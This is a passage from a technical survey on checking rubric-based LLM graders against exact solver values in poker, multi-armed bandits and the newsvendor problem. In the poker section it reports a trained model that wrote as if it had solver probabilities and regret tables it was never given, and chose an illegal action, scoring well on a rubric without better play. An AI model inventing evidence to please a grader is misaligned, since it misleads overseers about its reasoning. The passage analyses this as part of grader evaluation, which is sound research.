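The middle row of the table is the equilibrium case. The first player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, so calling and folding with the queen are both worth 0. Although neither action is better, the equilibrium strategy is to call a third of the time, because the frequency affects the first player's incentive to bluff. A bluff with the jack wins the two chips in the pot if the second player folds and loses one chip if the second player calls. The second player always calls with the king and folds the queen two-thirds of the time, so the bluff succeeds a third of the time and is worth $\frac{1}{3}\times 2 - \frac{2}{3}\times 1 = 0$. If the second player folded the queen more often, the first player could profit by bluffing with every jack.

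*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that any actions an equilibrium strategy mixes must have equal value, because otherwise the player could gain by choosing the better one more often. A grader that penalizes calling with the queen because the solver folds it more often would mark down an action with zero regret. Kingston and colleagues avoid this error by accepting every action whose value is within a millionth of the best. Larger games need a wider margin because their solutions are less exact. Wang and colleagues used a commercial solver that guarantees only that its strategies are within 0.3% of the pot from equilibrium, so tiny differences between its action values may be meaningless.

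This also affects benchmarks that count matches with a solver. PokerBench, published in 2025, contains 11,000 solved scenarios, and Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 53.55% for GPT-4 before any poker training. In their own test, they gave eight language-model setups written rules derived from solver output, which raised agreement with the solver's most frequent action from 57.2% to 76.1%. These percentages don't measure how much a player loses by disagreeing with the solver. A player who calls with the queen at equilibrium disagrees with the most frequent action but loses no expected value, while another disagreement could lose a whole stack.

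An agent can also have zero regret and still be exploitable. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expected-value mistakes, which lose chips against an equilibrium opponent, from frequency mistakes, which mix acceptable actions in the wrong proportions. In its rock-paper-scissors example, always playing rock has zero regret against an opponent who chooses at random, but an opponent who notices the habit can win every time. A single choice of rock does not reveal the habit, but the stated reason might. If an agent writes that it always folds a queen to a bet, a grader could reasonably object even though the fold loses no expected value at equilibrium.

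To avoid this ambiguity, researchers can tell both the agent and the grader how the opponent plays and calculate values against that opponent. Otherwise, regret measured against the actual opponent would penalize the agent for lacking information it could not have had. Values can differ greatly between opponents. In a Leduc experiment in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), the same equilibrium strategy was worth 0 chips per game against itself and 0.69 against a player who called or raised at random.

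### How Dai and colleagues graded poker reasoning

Dai and colleagues studied Leduc and limit Texas hold'em, which uses a full deck and fixed bet sizes. They sampled 20 reasoning traces from each model, a trace being the text in which the model works towards its action. GPT-4.1-mini scored each trace from 0 to 2 on three criteria:

- Heuristic reasoning earns 2 if the trace relies mainly on principles such as pot odds, and 0 if it relies on hunches.
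- Factual alignment earns 2 if the trace has no significant errors about matters such as the cards, the probabilities and the legal actions.
- Action-reasoning consistency earns 2 if the reasoning clearly supports the action that the model took.

For the first two criteria, the grader's prompt included win probabilities from a calculator. This makes factual errors easier to catch, because the grader doesn't have to estimate the odds itself. But a win probability alone isn't enough to determine an action's value.

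None of the three criteria measures whether the action was good. The factual prompt even includes an instruction not to penalize "strategic differences" such as preferring a raise to a call. A trace can therefore earn full marks for a serious mistake if its facts are right and its argument is principled and consistent. The criteria cover the information and reasoning links of the decision quality chain, but they don't cover the frame or require the agent to compare alternatives.

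One of the paper's examples shows that consistency between reasoning and action can be hard to judge. According to the main text, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, concluded that it should fold a weak hand but raised. In the full trace in the appendix, however, it concluded that "a raise is the optimal action". The mismatch does occur in another trace, in which GPT-4o argued that calling was the best decision and then folded, but the paper presents that trace as an example of other faults.

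### Do the scores rank agents as the chips do?

Each agent played 100 games of Leduc against each of four conventional poker programs, one of which used CFR+. Each set of 100 games was 50 deals played twice, with the players switching seats. The table gives the average rubric score and average chips won or lost across the four opponents. The last three agents are versions of Qwen2.5-7B with further training. Two of them began with cloning, in which the model learned to imitate about 5,000 expert-style traces. The outcome reward depended on the result of the game, and the regret reward on the CFR totals for each action.

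| Agent | Rubric average | Chips per 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.74 | −135.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.16 | −73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.34 | −9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.52 | +14.0 |
| o4-mini | 1.73 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, regret reward only | 1.15 | −59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cloning then outcome reward | 1.47 | −111.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, cloning then regret reward | 1.61 | −44.8 |

The paper does not calculate a correlation between the two columns, but Spearman's rank correlation is easy to work out from them:

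$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$d_i$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks, and $n$ is the number of agents. For the five untrained models, the rankings differ only in the order of the top two, which gives a correlation of 0.9. For the four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including the untrained one, the correlation is 0.2. Cloning followed by outcome reward raised the rubric average from 1.16 to 1.47, while the average result fell from −73.0 to −111.6 chips.

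The scores seem to separate strong models from weak ones but not versions of the same model, which resembles the difference between pooled and within-problem agreement. The samples are far too small to establish this. Five of the 120 possible orderings of five agents give a correlation of at least 0.9, so a random ordering would reach that level about 4% of the time. With four agents, swapping the nearly identical scores of 1.15 and 1.16 would raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.4. The scores are also averages for whole agents, so they can't show whether the grader correctly ranks different responses to the same hand.

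The chip results are noisy too. Burch and colleagues measured standard deviations of 3.5 and 5.8 chips per game in two Leduc match-ups. If the same applies here, an average over four sets of 100 games has a standard error of about 18 to 29 chips, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 25 to 41 chips. The drop of 38.6 chips could therefore be luck. These estimates are rough because the bet sizes may differ and playing each deal from both seats removes some of the luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 120 chips between Qwen2.5-3B and the three best models, but those three finished within about 23 chips of one another, which is too close to rank them.

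A more basic problem with the correlation of 0.2 is that two rows of the paper's results table may be mislabeled. The main text says that regret reward without cloning brought no improvement in Leduc, and cites a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1-mini. The table instead lists that loss under the version with cloning and outcome reward, and shows the version with regret reward and no cloning doing better than the untrained model against every opponent that both faced. If the table has those two labels reversed, the four versions rank in the same order by score and by chips, and the correlation is 1. An appendix attributes the loss to the same version as the table but still uses it as evidence about training without cloning, so the paper's text doesn't settle whether the table's labels are correct.

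### Better-sounding reasoning without better play

Dai and colleagues also report an experiment that does not depend on those two rows. It tests ToolPoker, the system they propose, which is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that can query a solver while it reasons. ToolPoker is rewarded during training for matching the solver's action, following the required format and calling the solver successfully. The team also trained a version without the reward for matching the solver's action, and reported its results against three of the four opponents.

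| Version | Heuristic reasoning | Factual alignment | Consistency | Rubric average | Chips, three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | 1.16 | −66.3 |
| ToolPoker without the action reward | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.45 | 1.47 | −61.7 |
| Full ToolPoker | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | 1.94 | +3.2 |

The paper gives an average of 1.58 for the version without the action reward, but its three scores average 1.47. The 1.47 average is 0.31 higher than the untrained model's, while the result hardly changed. Most of the increase came from heuristic reasoning, and consistency fell. Heuristic reasoning also accounted for most of the increase in the version with cloning and outcome reward, where it rose from 0.95 to 1.89 while the other two scores moved by only 0.02.

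The training data help to explain this. GPT-5-mini wrote the traces for cloning from a template that covered hand ranges, pot size and the solver's action probabilities. The team then filtered out poor traces using the rubric's three criteria, so the model was imitating text selected to score well. It could also learn the vocabulary of game theory more easily than the calculations.

In one trace from the version trained with cloning and regret reward, the model holds a queen in Leduc, the shared card is a king, and the legal actions are fold, check and raise. The model writes that CFR "prescribes calling here with probability 1.0", adds that the regret tables favor only calling, and calls. Calling isn't legal, and the model's prompt included neither a regret table nor a solver's recommendation. The training template did supply solver probabilities, so the model had presumably learned to write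 as if it had them. By the wording of the grading prompts, this trace should lose marks for factual alignment but get full marks for consistency, and it could easily do well on heuristic reasoning because it uses the right terms.

Full ToolPoker improved on both measures. Adding it and ReTool, another solver-assisted version, to the four versions of Qwen2.5-7B raises the rank correlation from 0.2 to 0.77. This is weak support for the rubric because both systems can copy the solver's action and repeat its probabilities, so the solver can improve both their play and their factual score.

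### The grader's validation

Dai and colleagues checked their grader on 20 professional-style traces they had produced with GPT-5, and all 20 received the maximum score of 2 on every criterion. Because the set contained no bad traces, a grader that gave 2 to everything would have done equally well, so the test cannot show that the grader tells good reasoning from bad. They interpret the result as evidence of strong agreement with human judgment.

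The five untrained models averaged between 0.74 and 1.73, so the grader does not give 2 to everything. The team had also tried it on a small set of good, medium and poor traces, revising the criteria until the grader reproduced the team's own scores. This shows that the prompts could fit those examples, but not how they perform on new ones.

They also compared GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5 as graders of ToolPoker's traces in limit Texas hold'em. Their average scores were 1.94 and 1.91. Both are so close to the maximum that the comparison reveals little, and the two graders could have similar averages even if they disagreed about which traces were flawed.

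A more informative validation would include traces with known defects, such as a misread card or a reversed final action. It could also compare the grader's scores with the regret of each action, which the solver could calculate because CFR+ already provides the values in Leduc. The project had both the grader and the solver, so this comparison would have required little extra work.

### Removing luck from poker results

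Researchers who want to use poker results as a reference can remove much of the luck from them. AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, begins with the observed result and adds a correction for each random event. In simplified form,

$$\hat{v} = v + \sum_k \left(\mathbb{E}[u_k] - u_k^{\text{obs}}\right)$$

where $v$ is the number of chips won, $\mathbb{E}[u_k]$ is the estimated value of the position averaged over everything that could have happened at event $k$, and $u_k^{\text{obs}}$ is the estimate after what actually happened. If a player's position was worth 2 chips before a card and 8 after it, the card brought 6 chips of luck and the method subtracts 6.

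Luck in poker comes from both the cards and the players' random choices. If the researchers know one player's strategy, AIVAT can also treat that player's choices as random events and correct for them. It also averages over the other private cards that this player might have held while making the same choices. Each correction is zero on average, so poor estimates leave more noise but do not bias the result.

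Burch and colleagues reduced the standard deviation in no-limit Texas hold'em, where players choose their own bet sizes, from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per game, so researchers need only about a tenth as many games. In Leduc against the random caller-raiser, the standard deviation fell from 5.8 to 1.4. A reduction similar to the one in Leduc would have cut the number of games Dai and colleagues needed by a factor of about 16. One of their opponents was a CFR+ program whose strategy they could have supplied.

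Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to equilibrium, and used AIVAT to adjust the results. They report results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand) per 100 hands. GPT-5.4's raw result was a win of 29.05. Averaging over the hands that GTO Wizard AI might have held reduces this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for lucky choices by the opponent leaves −17.84. Claude Opus 4.6 went from +20.94 to −20.35. GPT-5.3 had the smallest adjusted loss, 16.04, although five models had better raw results. Since raw results can be this far off over 5,000 hands, they are a poor reference for checking a grader over 100.

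Researchers have to fix the value estimates before anyone sees the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* by fitting estimates to hands that professionals had already played with the poker program Pluribus. One set of estimates made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because the players' winnings and losses must sum to zero. With other estimates, they could make the same player either a statistically significant winner or loser. Researchers testing rubric graders should likewise choose the solver, opponent and margin for ties before comparing any scores.

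Even a perfect AIVAT result is an average value for a whole strategy against one opponent, so it can help compare agents but does not identify which decisions lost chips. Checking the score of a particular decision requires the value of each action in the state where the decision was made.

### Checking beliefs and actions with a solver

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) suggests why a language model can explain poker well but play it badly. The model can explain pot odds or the purpose of a bluff when asked, but during a hand several such ideas apply at once and it often follows the wrong one. The PokerSkill system uses fixed rules to classify each situation, retrieves advice that expert players wrote for it and limits the model to reasonable actions. With this system, the luck-adjusted loss against GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands for GPT-5.5 and from 20.4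 to 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These results fit the explanation but don't isolate it, because the system also supplies tables of which hands to play and labels the model's cards, which models are known to misread. Provost and colleagues found that even GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own hand wrong about 2% of the time. Still, if Li and colleagues are right, a criterion that rewards mentioning pot odds would mostly measure knowledge that the models already have. A better criterion would reward the agent for applying the consideration that matters in the particular hand.

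Kingston and colleagues tested the link between information and action without a grader. They asked three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters to choose an action and, in a separate call, to state the probability of each thing the opponent might be hiding. They compared the stated probabilities with those implied by equilibrium play, and checked whether the action was a best response to the stated probabilities. The distance between the two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. In the Kuhn example, a player with the queen who thinks a jack and a king are equally likely, when the true chances are 25% and 75%, has a distance of 0.25. The models' average distances across the games were between 0.250 and 0.288.

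Without memory of earlier games, the models put between 0.390 and 0.528 of their probability on actions that were best responses to their stated beliefs. Random choice would have scored between 0.361 and 0.376. In situations where a model's action varied with what it saw, Qwen beat chance by 0.19 and Mistral by 0.17, while OLMo was 0.04 below it. By contrast, the untrained models in Dai and colleagues' Leduc study scored between 1.53 and 1.87 out of 2 for consistency. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different models and the rubric measures only whether the written argument supports the action. But an argument can lead clearly to an action that is wrong by the agent's own estimates, an error that the solver can detect but a consistency score may miss.

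The solver-based check also has weaknesses. The two model calls describe the opponent differently, and a model may act on a belief that it does not state in the second one. A wrong belief can also lead to an action with zero regret. The player who wrongly thinks that a jack and a king are equally likely should call with the queen, and at equilibrium that call loses no expected value. A grader would still be right to lower the score for information.

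Kingston and colleagues also found a practical obstacle to testing graders within a problem. Without sampling randomness, the models' actions never varied with the state in 16 of the 46 combinations of model, game and opponent that could reveal such variation. With a little randomness, this happened in 5. A study may therefore need to draw its responses to each hand from several models or prompts.

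None of these studies compares a rubric grader's scores with the expected value lost through the same decisions. The runs by Provost and colleagues would be a natural starting point, because the models had to give a one- or two-sentence reason for every action. Reasons this short would test whether a rubric grader scores a good decision highly when the agent hasn't written out every step.

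## Bandits: exploration, correct explanations and the value of the arm chosen

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoff rates it does not know. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, so researchers call each option an arm and each choice a pull. The agent sees only the payoff of the arm it pulls. It can exploit by pulling the arm that looks best so far, or explore by pulling another arm to learn about it.

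Bandits have no opponent, so a solver does not need to know anyone else's strategy. But the value of a pull includes how the agent can use what it learns in later pulls, so a grader that counts only the next payoff can rank a worse arm above a better one.

### A two-arm example

Arm A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Arm B also pays 1 or nothing, but its rate is unknown, and before the first pull every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This starting assumption is a uniform prior. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the chance that B pays on the next pull is

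$$m = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

Dynamic programming finds the value of each pull by working backwards from the last one. Let $V_n(s,f)$ be the value of having $n$ pulls left with that record. Then

$$Q_n(A) = 0.55 + V_{n-1}(s,f)$$

$$Q_n(B) = m\,[1 + V_{n-1}(s+1,f)] + (1-m)\,V_{n-1}(s,f+1)$$

where $V_n$ is the larger of the two and $V_0$ is 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same method for any number of unknown arms.

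Suppose three pulls are left and the agent starts with B. Half the time B pays, and the agent should pull it again. If B pays a second time, the last pull of B is worth 0.75, and if it does not, the agent switches to A for 0.55. Those two pulls are together worth $\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\times 0.75 + \frac{1}{3}\times 0.55 = 1.35$. The other half of the time B pays nothing, and the agent pulls A twice for 1.10. Starting with B is therefore worth

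$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1.35) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.10) = 1.725$$

Starting with A is worth 0.55 plus the value of two pulls with B still untried, which is 1.108, for a total of 1.658.

| Pulls left | Value of A | Value of B | Regret of the worse arm | Rate at which A would equal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.108 | 0.008 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.658 | 1.725 | 0.067 | 0.591 |

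An agent that pulls A with three pulls left might justify the choice by saying that 0.55 is more than 0.50. Both numbers are right, but the agent has treated three decisions as one. The comparison still looks like a proper expected-value argument, so a grader that rewards the higher immediate payoff will prefer this response to the better one.

### The Gittins index

The last column of the table shows how good a known arm must be before trying B stops being worthwhile. The figure rises with the number of pulls left because the agent has more time to use what it learns. For endless play, the usual approach is to discount later payoffs, so that a payoff $t$ pulls from now counts for $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. The break-even rate is then the arm's Gittins index:

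$$G = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

Here $r_t$ is the payoff at pull $t$ and $\tau$ is any rule for when to stop pulling the arm. The index is the best discounted average payoff the agent can get from the arm if it can stop whenever the results are poor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an untried arm with a uniform prior has an index of about 0.70, so the agent should try it even if another arm is known to pay 0.69.

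*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces the exact solution by dynamic programming to Bellman in 1956 and the index to Gittins in 1979. Gittins showed that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal when play is endless and rewards are discounted. This takes much less computation because the program can calculate each arm's index separately, whereas dynamic programming has to cover every combination of the arms' records.

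The number of those records grows quickly. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) reports a program that solves two-armed problems of up to 1,440 pulls on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Five unknown arms and 100 pulls produce about 43 trillion possible records. But with ten pulls left, a five-armed problem has about 92,000 records to consider, whatever happened earlier. Researchers who want exact values for a grader test can therefore use decisions near the end of a run.

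### Regret that depends on hidden payoff rates

Bandit studies usually measure regret as the best arm's true rate minus the chosen arm's true rate, neither of which the agent knows. If B's true rate is 0.3, the regret is 0.25 for pulling B and zero for pulling A, even though B was the better choice with three pulls left.

Averaging over B's possible rates does not fix this. The average regret is 0.151 for B and 0.101 for A, and the difference of 0.05 is just the difference in immediate payoff. Regret summed over a whole run does reflect whether exploration was worthwhile. But regret for a single pull leaves out the value of the information gained, so a grader checked against it would look better if it penalized exploration.

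*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark for agents in long-running tasks, applies a similar principle by giving its reference policy the same information as the agent. If the reference policy saw hidden information, researchers could not distinguish agents that did not know something from agents that knew it and failed to act. The values in the two-arm example also use only information the agent has, as long as researchers tell it the prior.

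### Correct calculations followed by greedy choices

An agent can also calculate the value of exploring and then fail to explore. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this with the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives each arm the score

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it and $t$ is the number of the current step. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is infinite for an untried arm, so the rule tries every arm once before repeating any.

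They asked Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 bandits of 50 pulls each. They counted a rationale as correct if the arm it scored highest was the true highest-scoring arm, and 87% of rationales were correct. After a correct rationale, the model chose the highest-scoring arm 21% of the time and the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried (a greedy choice) 58% of the time.

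The paper reports these figures inconsistently. Its introduction gives the greedy share as 64%, and an appendix gives the share of correct rationales as 89%. According to a caption, the 87% is the sum of a row that includes the greedy and optimal choices. If so, the 58% greedy and 21% optimal figures are shares of all decisions, and the shares after a correct rationale are about 67% and 24%. On any of these readings, most correct rationales led to a greedy choice.

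Under these definitions, the greedy arm and the optimal arm can differ only while some arm is untried. The gap is therefore a failure to try new arms, and it is easy to work out that an untried arm has an infinite score. When Schmied and colleagues made Gemma2 27B try every arm first, it came close to matching the UCB rule.

In the sample response from Schmied and colleagues, the model gives blue a score of 1.17, green a score of 1.47 and the other buttons an infinite score, then writes that green has the highest score and presses it. They present this as knowing the right answer and acting wrongly, but the written conclusion is already wrong. Their program would count the rationale as correct because it compared only the calculated scores. A rubric grader that read the whole text could reasonably fail the reasoning. It could also catch an arithmetic error, since blue's score should be about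 1.6 given the payoffs the model lists.

The arm with the highest UCB score may also not be the one with the highest expected value. With one pull left in the two-arm example, a rule that always pulls untried arms first would pull B and lose 0.05. In tests with 20 arms and 50 pulls, the two larger Gemma2 models had lower total regret than the UCB rule, which spends its first 20 pulls trying each arm once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short run, but the agents' instructions included the number of pulls, so the length of the run was part of the problem. Some of the greedy choices may have been good decisions, and the percentages do not show how much expected value the others lost.

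### When one score covers the explanation and the action

As in the first poker example, a combined score can be higher for the worse decision. If a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, three for the explanation and one for the action, a response that calculates correctly but chooses the wrong arm scores 0.75, while one that chooses the right arm without an explanation scores 0.25.

Giving zero to any response that chooses a wrong arm would improve agreement with regret only if the grader could solve the problem itself. A consistency criterion like the one used in poker would penalize an agent that argued for an untried arm but pulled green. It could miss the sample response above, because the written conclusion and the action agree. Researchers should report explanation and action scores separately, at least until they know how each relates to regret.

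The same experiments show that good decisions do not require a written explanation. Schmied and colleagues trained models to imitate the UCB rule, either writing out the calculations or giving only the action. Both versions had about as little regret as the rule. A rubric for explanations would score them very differently. Written reasoning did matter when Gemma2 2B learned from its own payoffs. When trained without reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model that reasoned first.

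The gap between knowing and acting also depends on how researchers measure it. *PaperGuide* (2026) includes a similar test with three arms, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in 13.7% of steps and acted on 41.6% of those. Guessing would identify the best arm a third of the time, so many responses probably contained no usable calculation. The 41.6% action rate is not far above that one-third baseline.

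Newer models that reason before acting may have a smaller gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models use external tools when they need them. It took the share of cases with a right judgment and a wrong action and subtracted the share with a wrong judgment and a right action. On tasks that all required a tool, the difference was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the thinking version. However, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) concludes from experiments in text-based grid worlds that some failures still come from how agents turn available information into action.

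### How well language models explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, the early study that later work most resembles. Most of their tests used five arms, one that gave a reward 60% of the time and four that did so 40% of the time. The only combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's results and instructions to reason step by step. In more than 60% of its 500-pull runs with the basic prompt, GPT-4 hardly ever chose the best arm.

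Payoffs alone would have hidden this failure in shorter runs. Over 100 pulls, a GPT-4 setup had a higher median payoff than the UCB rule, even though it never returned to the best arm in the second half of 40% of its runs, compared with 2% for UCB. The setup had only ten runs, and in some of them it found the best arm early by luck.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tried to diagnose the models from single choices. They showed each model a record of 30 pulls and checked whether it then picked the arm with the best average or the one pulled least. The results depended heavily on how the record was generated. For example, the UCB rule picked the least-used arm 46% of the time when the record came from random pulls, but 9% of the time when it came from UCB's own pulls. They concluded that single choices make it hard to tell whether an agent is too greedy.

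Exact values largely remove this difficulty. In the two-arm example, always pulling A has a regret of 0.067 with three pulls left, 0.008 with two and 0 with one. The total, 0.075, is the difference between optimal play, worth 1.725, and three pulls of A, worth 1.65. A grader that scored each decision by its regret would therefore also identify an agent that never explores, even though no single greedy choice proves the habit.

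Studies from 2026 still find agents that settle on an arm too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents to give work to across 50 rounds. They usually committed to one within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. Misleading arm names can have a similar effect. In three-arm tests in *Semantic Bandits* (2026), they raised normalized regret from 0.00 to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

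Some current models retest options too often, which is the opposite of choosing greedily on too little evidence. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory search in which an agent had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, and could use each one to test a new candidate or retest an old one. On an artificial set of candidates, a simple scripted rule spent 24% of its measurements on retests. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 14%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, Claude Opus 4.7 75%, and DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more than 90%. All five models ended with a worse candidate than the scripted rule did. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the rule on one of two real protein datasets, though that lead is uncertain.

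Karim and Keon then looked for the cause of the excessive retesting. Giving the three heaviest retesters a summary of their measurements changed the share of retests by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it for all three. In terms of the decision quality chain, these agents had too few alternatives. A grader that scored only how carefully they analyzed their measurements would miss this problem.

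Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured how well agents gather evidence separately from how well they use it, with an exact reference for both. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The agent presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Dynamic programming gives a best possible success rate of 67.8%. To measure the loss from poor evidence, they kept each agent's presses but replaced its final answer with the most probable one. The remaining loss came from the agent's own final answer.

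Extended reasoning reduced the loss from final answers by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0 points. Every model gathered evidence less well than the human participants did. A single score for reasoning could therefore rise mostly because agents interpret evidence better, while their choice of what to investigate hardly improves. The best strategy in this task is to keep pressing the available button that currently seems most likely to be biased, so a criterion that rewards variety would penalize optimal play.

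### What a study of bandit grading would have to measure

The closest existing work to a rubric grader for bandits is *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which five models chose batches of experiments from seven datasets. A language-model judge read the models' reasoning and scored their intent to explore from 0 to 1. The reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but the intent scores had zero correlation with how rare the chosen experiments were or how much they differed from earlier ones, and only a weak positive correlation with how much new ground they covered.

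Akke and colleagues believe that the models sincerely tried to explore but stayed too close to the examples in their prompts. Nearly all of these responses would pass a criterion that requires considering exploration, so the criterion would reveal little about their choices. But the study did not calculate the expected value of each choice, and unusual experiments can be bad choices.

No published study seems to compare a language model's grades for bandit choices with exact expected values. Such a study would give agents a record of past pulls, the prior and the number of pulls left, then calculate each arm's value by dynamic programming. The most revealing test would keep the responses fixed and change only the number of pulls left. For example, "Pull B, because it is untried and may turn out to be better" has a regret of 0.05 with one pull left and 0 with three, while "Pull A, because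 0.55 is more than 0.50" has regrets of 0 and 0.067. A good grader should reverse its ranking of the two responses, while one that always favors exploration or high immediate payoffs would rank them the same way both times.

The study should also give the arms neutral names, because a misleading name could bias the grader and the agent in the same way. It should report selection regret, since getting the order wrong with two pulls left lowers expected value by only 0.008.

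## Inventory: order quantities with a known best answer

In the simplest inventory problem, one short formula gives the best order and another gives the regret of every other order, so researchers can find the correct answers for thousands of grader tests with almost no computation. Valuing an arm in a bandit problem takes more work because it means working backwards through every possible future pull.

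### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Each paper costs $c$ and sells for $p$. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and customers who find none left go elsewhere. The only decision is how many papers, $q$, to order.

One more paper always costs $c$, but it brings in $p$ only if demand $D$ is higher than $q$. It is worth buying as long as $p \cdot P(D > q)$ is more than $c$, so the best order $q^*$ is where the two are equal:

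$$P(D \leq q^*) = \frac{p-c}{p}$$

The right-hand side is the critical ratio. If it is 0.75, the seller should order enough to satisfy every customer on 75% of days.

Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, ran a well-known experiment with a price of 12 francs and a unit cost of 3 or 9. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. It is simpler to treat it as uniform from 0 to 300. Demand then falls short of the order with probability $q/300$, by $q/2$ on average, so expected sales are $q - q^2/600$ and expected profit is

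$$12\left(q - \frac{q^2}{600}\right) - cq = (12-c)\,q - \frac{q^2}{50}$$

At a cost of 3, the critical ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 225, which is worth 1,012.5 francs. At a cost of 9, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75, worth 112.5 francs. At either cost, any other order $q$ within the demand range has a regret of $(q-q^*)^2/50$.

### The same regret on two scales

Ordering 150, the average demand, has a regret of 112.5 at both costs. At a cost of 3, that regret is 11% of the attainable profit, and the seller still expects to earn 900. At a cost of 9, it is all of the attainable profit, so the seller expects to break even.

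Converting francs to percentages doesn't affect how a grader ranks responses to one problem, because it divides all their regrets by the same number. But it can greatly change an average over problems. Suppose each of the two problems has two responses, one that orders the best quantity and one that orders 150. Grader A prefers the better response at a cost of 3 and the worse one at a cost of 9, and grader B does the reverse. In francs, both graders do exactly as well as random choice, a recovery of 0%. As a share of attainable profit, recovery is −80% for A and 80% for B.

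Percentages of attainable profit also become extreme when margins are thin. At a unit cost of 11, the best order earns only 12.5 francs, and ordering 150 has a regret of 312.5 francs, or 2,500%. A few such problems could determine a grader's whole result. Researchers can instead divide regret by the gap in expected profit between the best and worst orders from 0 to 300. That gap is 1,012.5 francs at costs of both 3 and 9, so ordering 150 would count as 11% in each case. Francs make sense if the grader will help someone earn as much as possible in total, and a relative scale makes sense if each problem should count about equally. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the scores.

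### Poor reasoning that costs little

Regret grows with the square of the error, so orders near the best one lose very little. At a cost of 3, any order from 200 to 250 has a regret of at most 12.5, about 1% of the attainable profit. An agent that picks 200 because it is "a round number safely above average" therefore does well, while one that derives the critical ratio correctly but misreads 0.75 as 0.25 orders 75 and has a regret of 450.

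A grader that scores the second argument higher disagrees with the regret ranking, but it may be right about the reasoning. Varying the unit cost helps distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. The agent that always orders 200 has a regret of 312.5 at a unit cost of 9, so its average regret over several costs will show that it is guessing. It would score well on a test that used only high-margin products.

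### What a forecast is worth

The newsvendor also puts an exact price on information. If the seller knew demand in advance, it would order exactly that amount and earn 9 francs on each unit at a cost of 3. Average demand is 150, so this would bring in 1,350 on average. The value of perfect information is the gain over the best order without it:

$$1{,}350 - 1{,}012.5 = 337.5$$

No forecast can be worth more than this. A report that revealed only whether demand would be above or below 150 would be worth half as much, 168.75, because it halves the range of demand the seller must plan for. An agent that paid 200 for this report would lose 31.25 on average, even if seeking more evidence sounded responsible. Researchers can offer the same report at different prices and check whether a criterion for information rewards buying it only when it is worth the price.

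The 337.5 is also the average amount by which the best order chosen before demand is known falls short of the best order in hindsight. A reference that uses actual demand would count this shortfall as the agent's error.

### How people order

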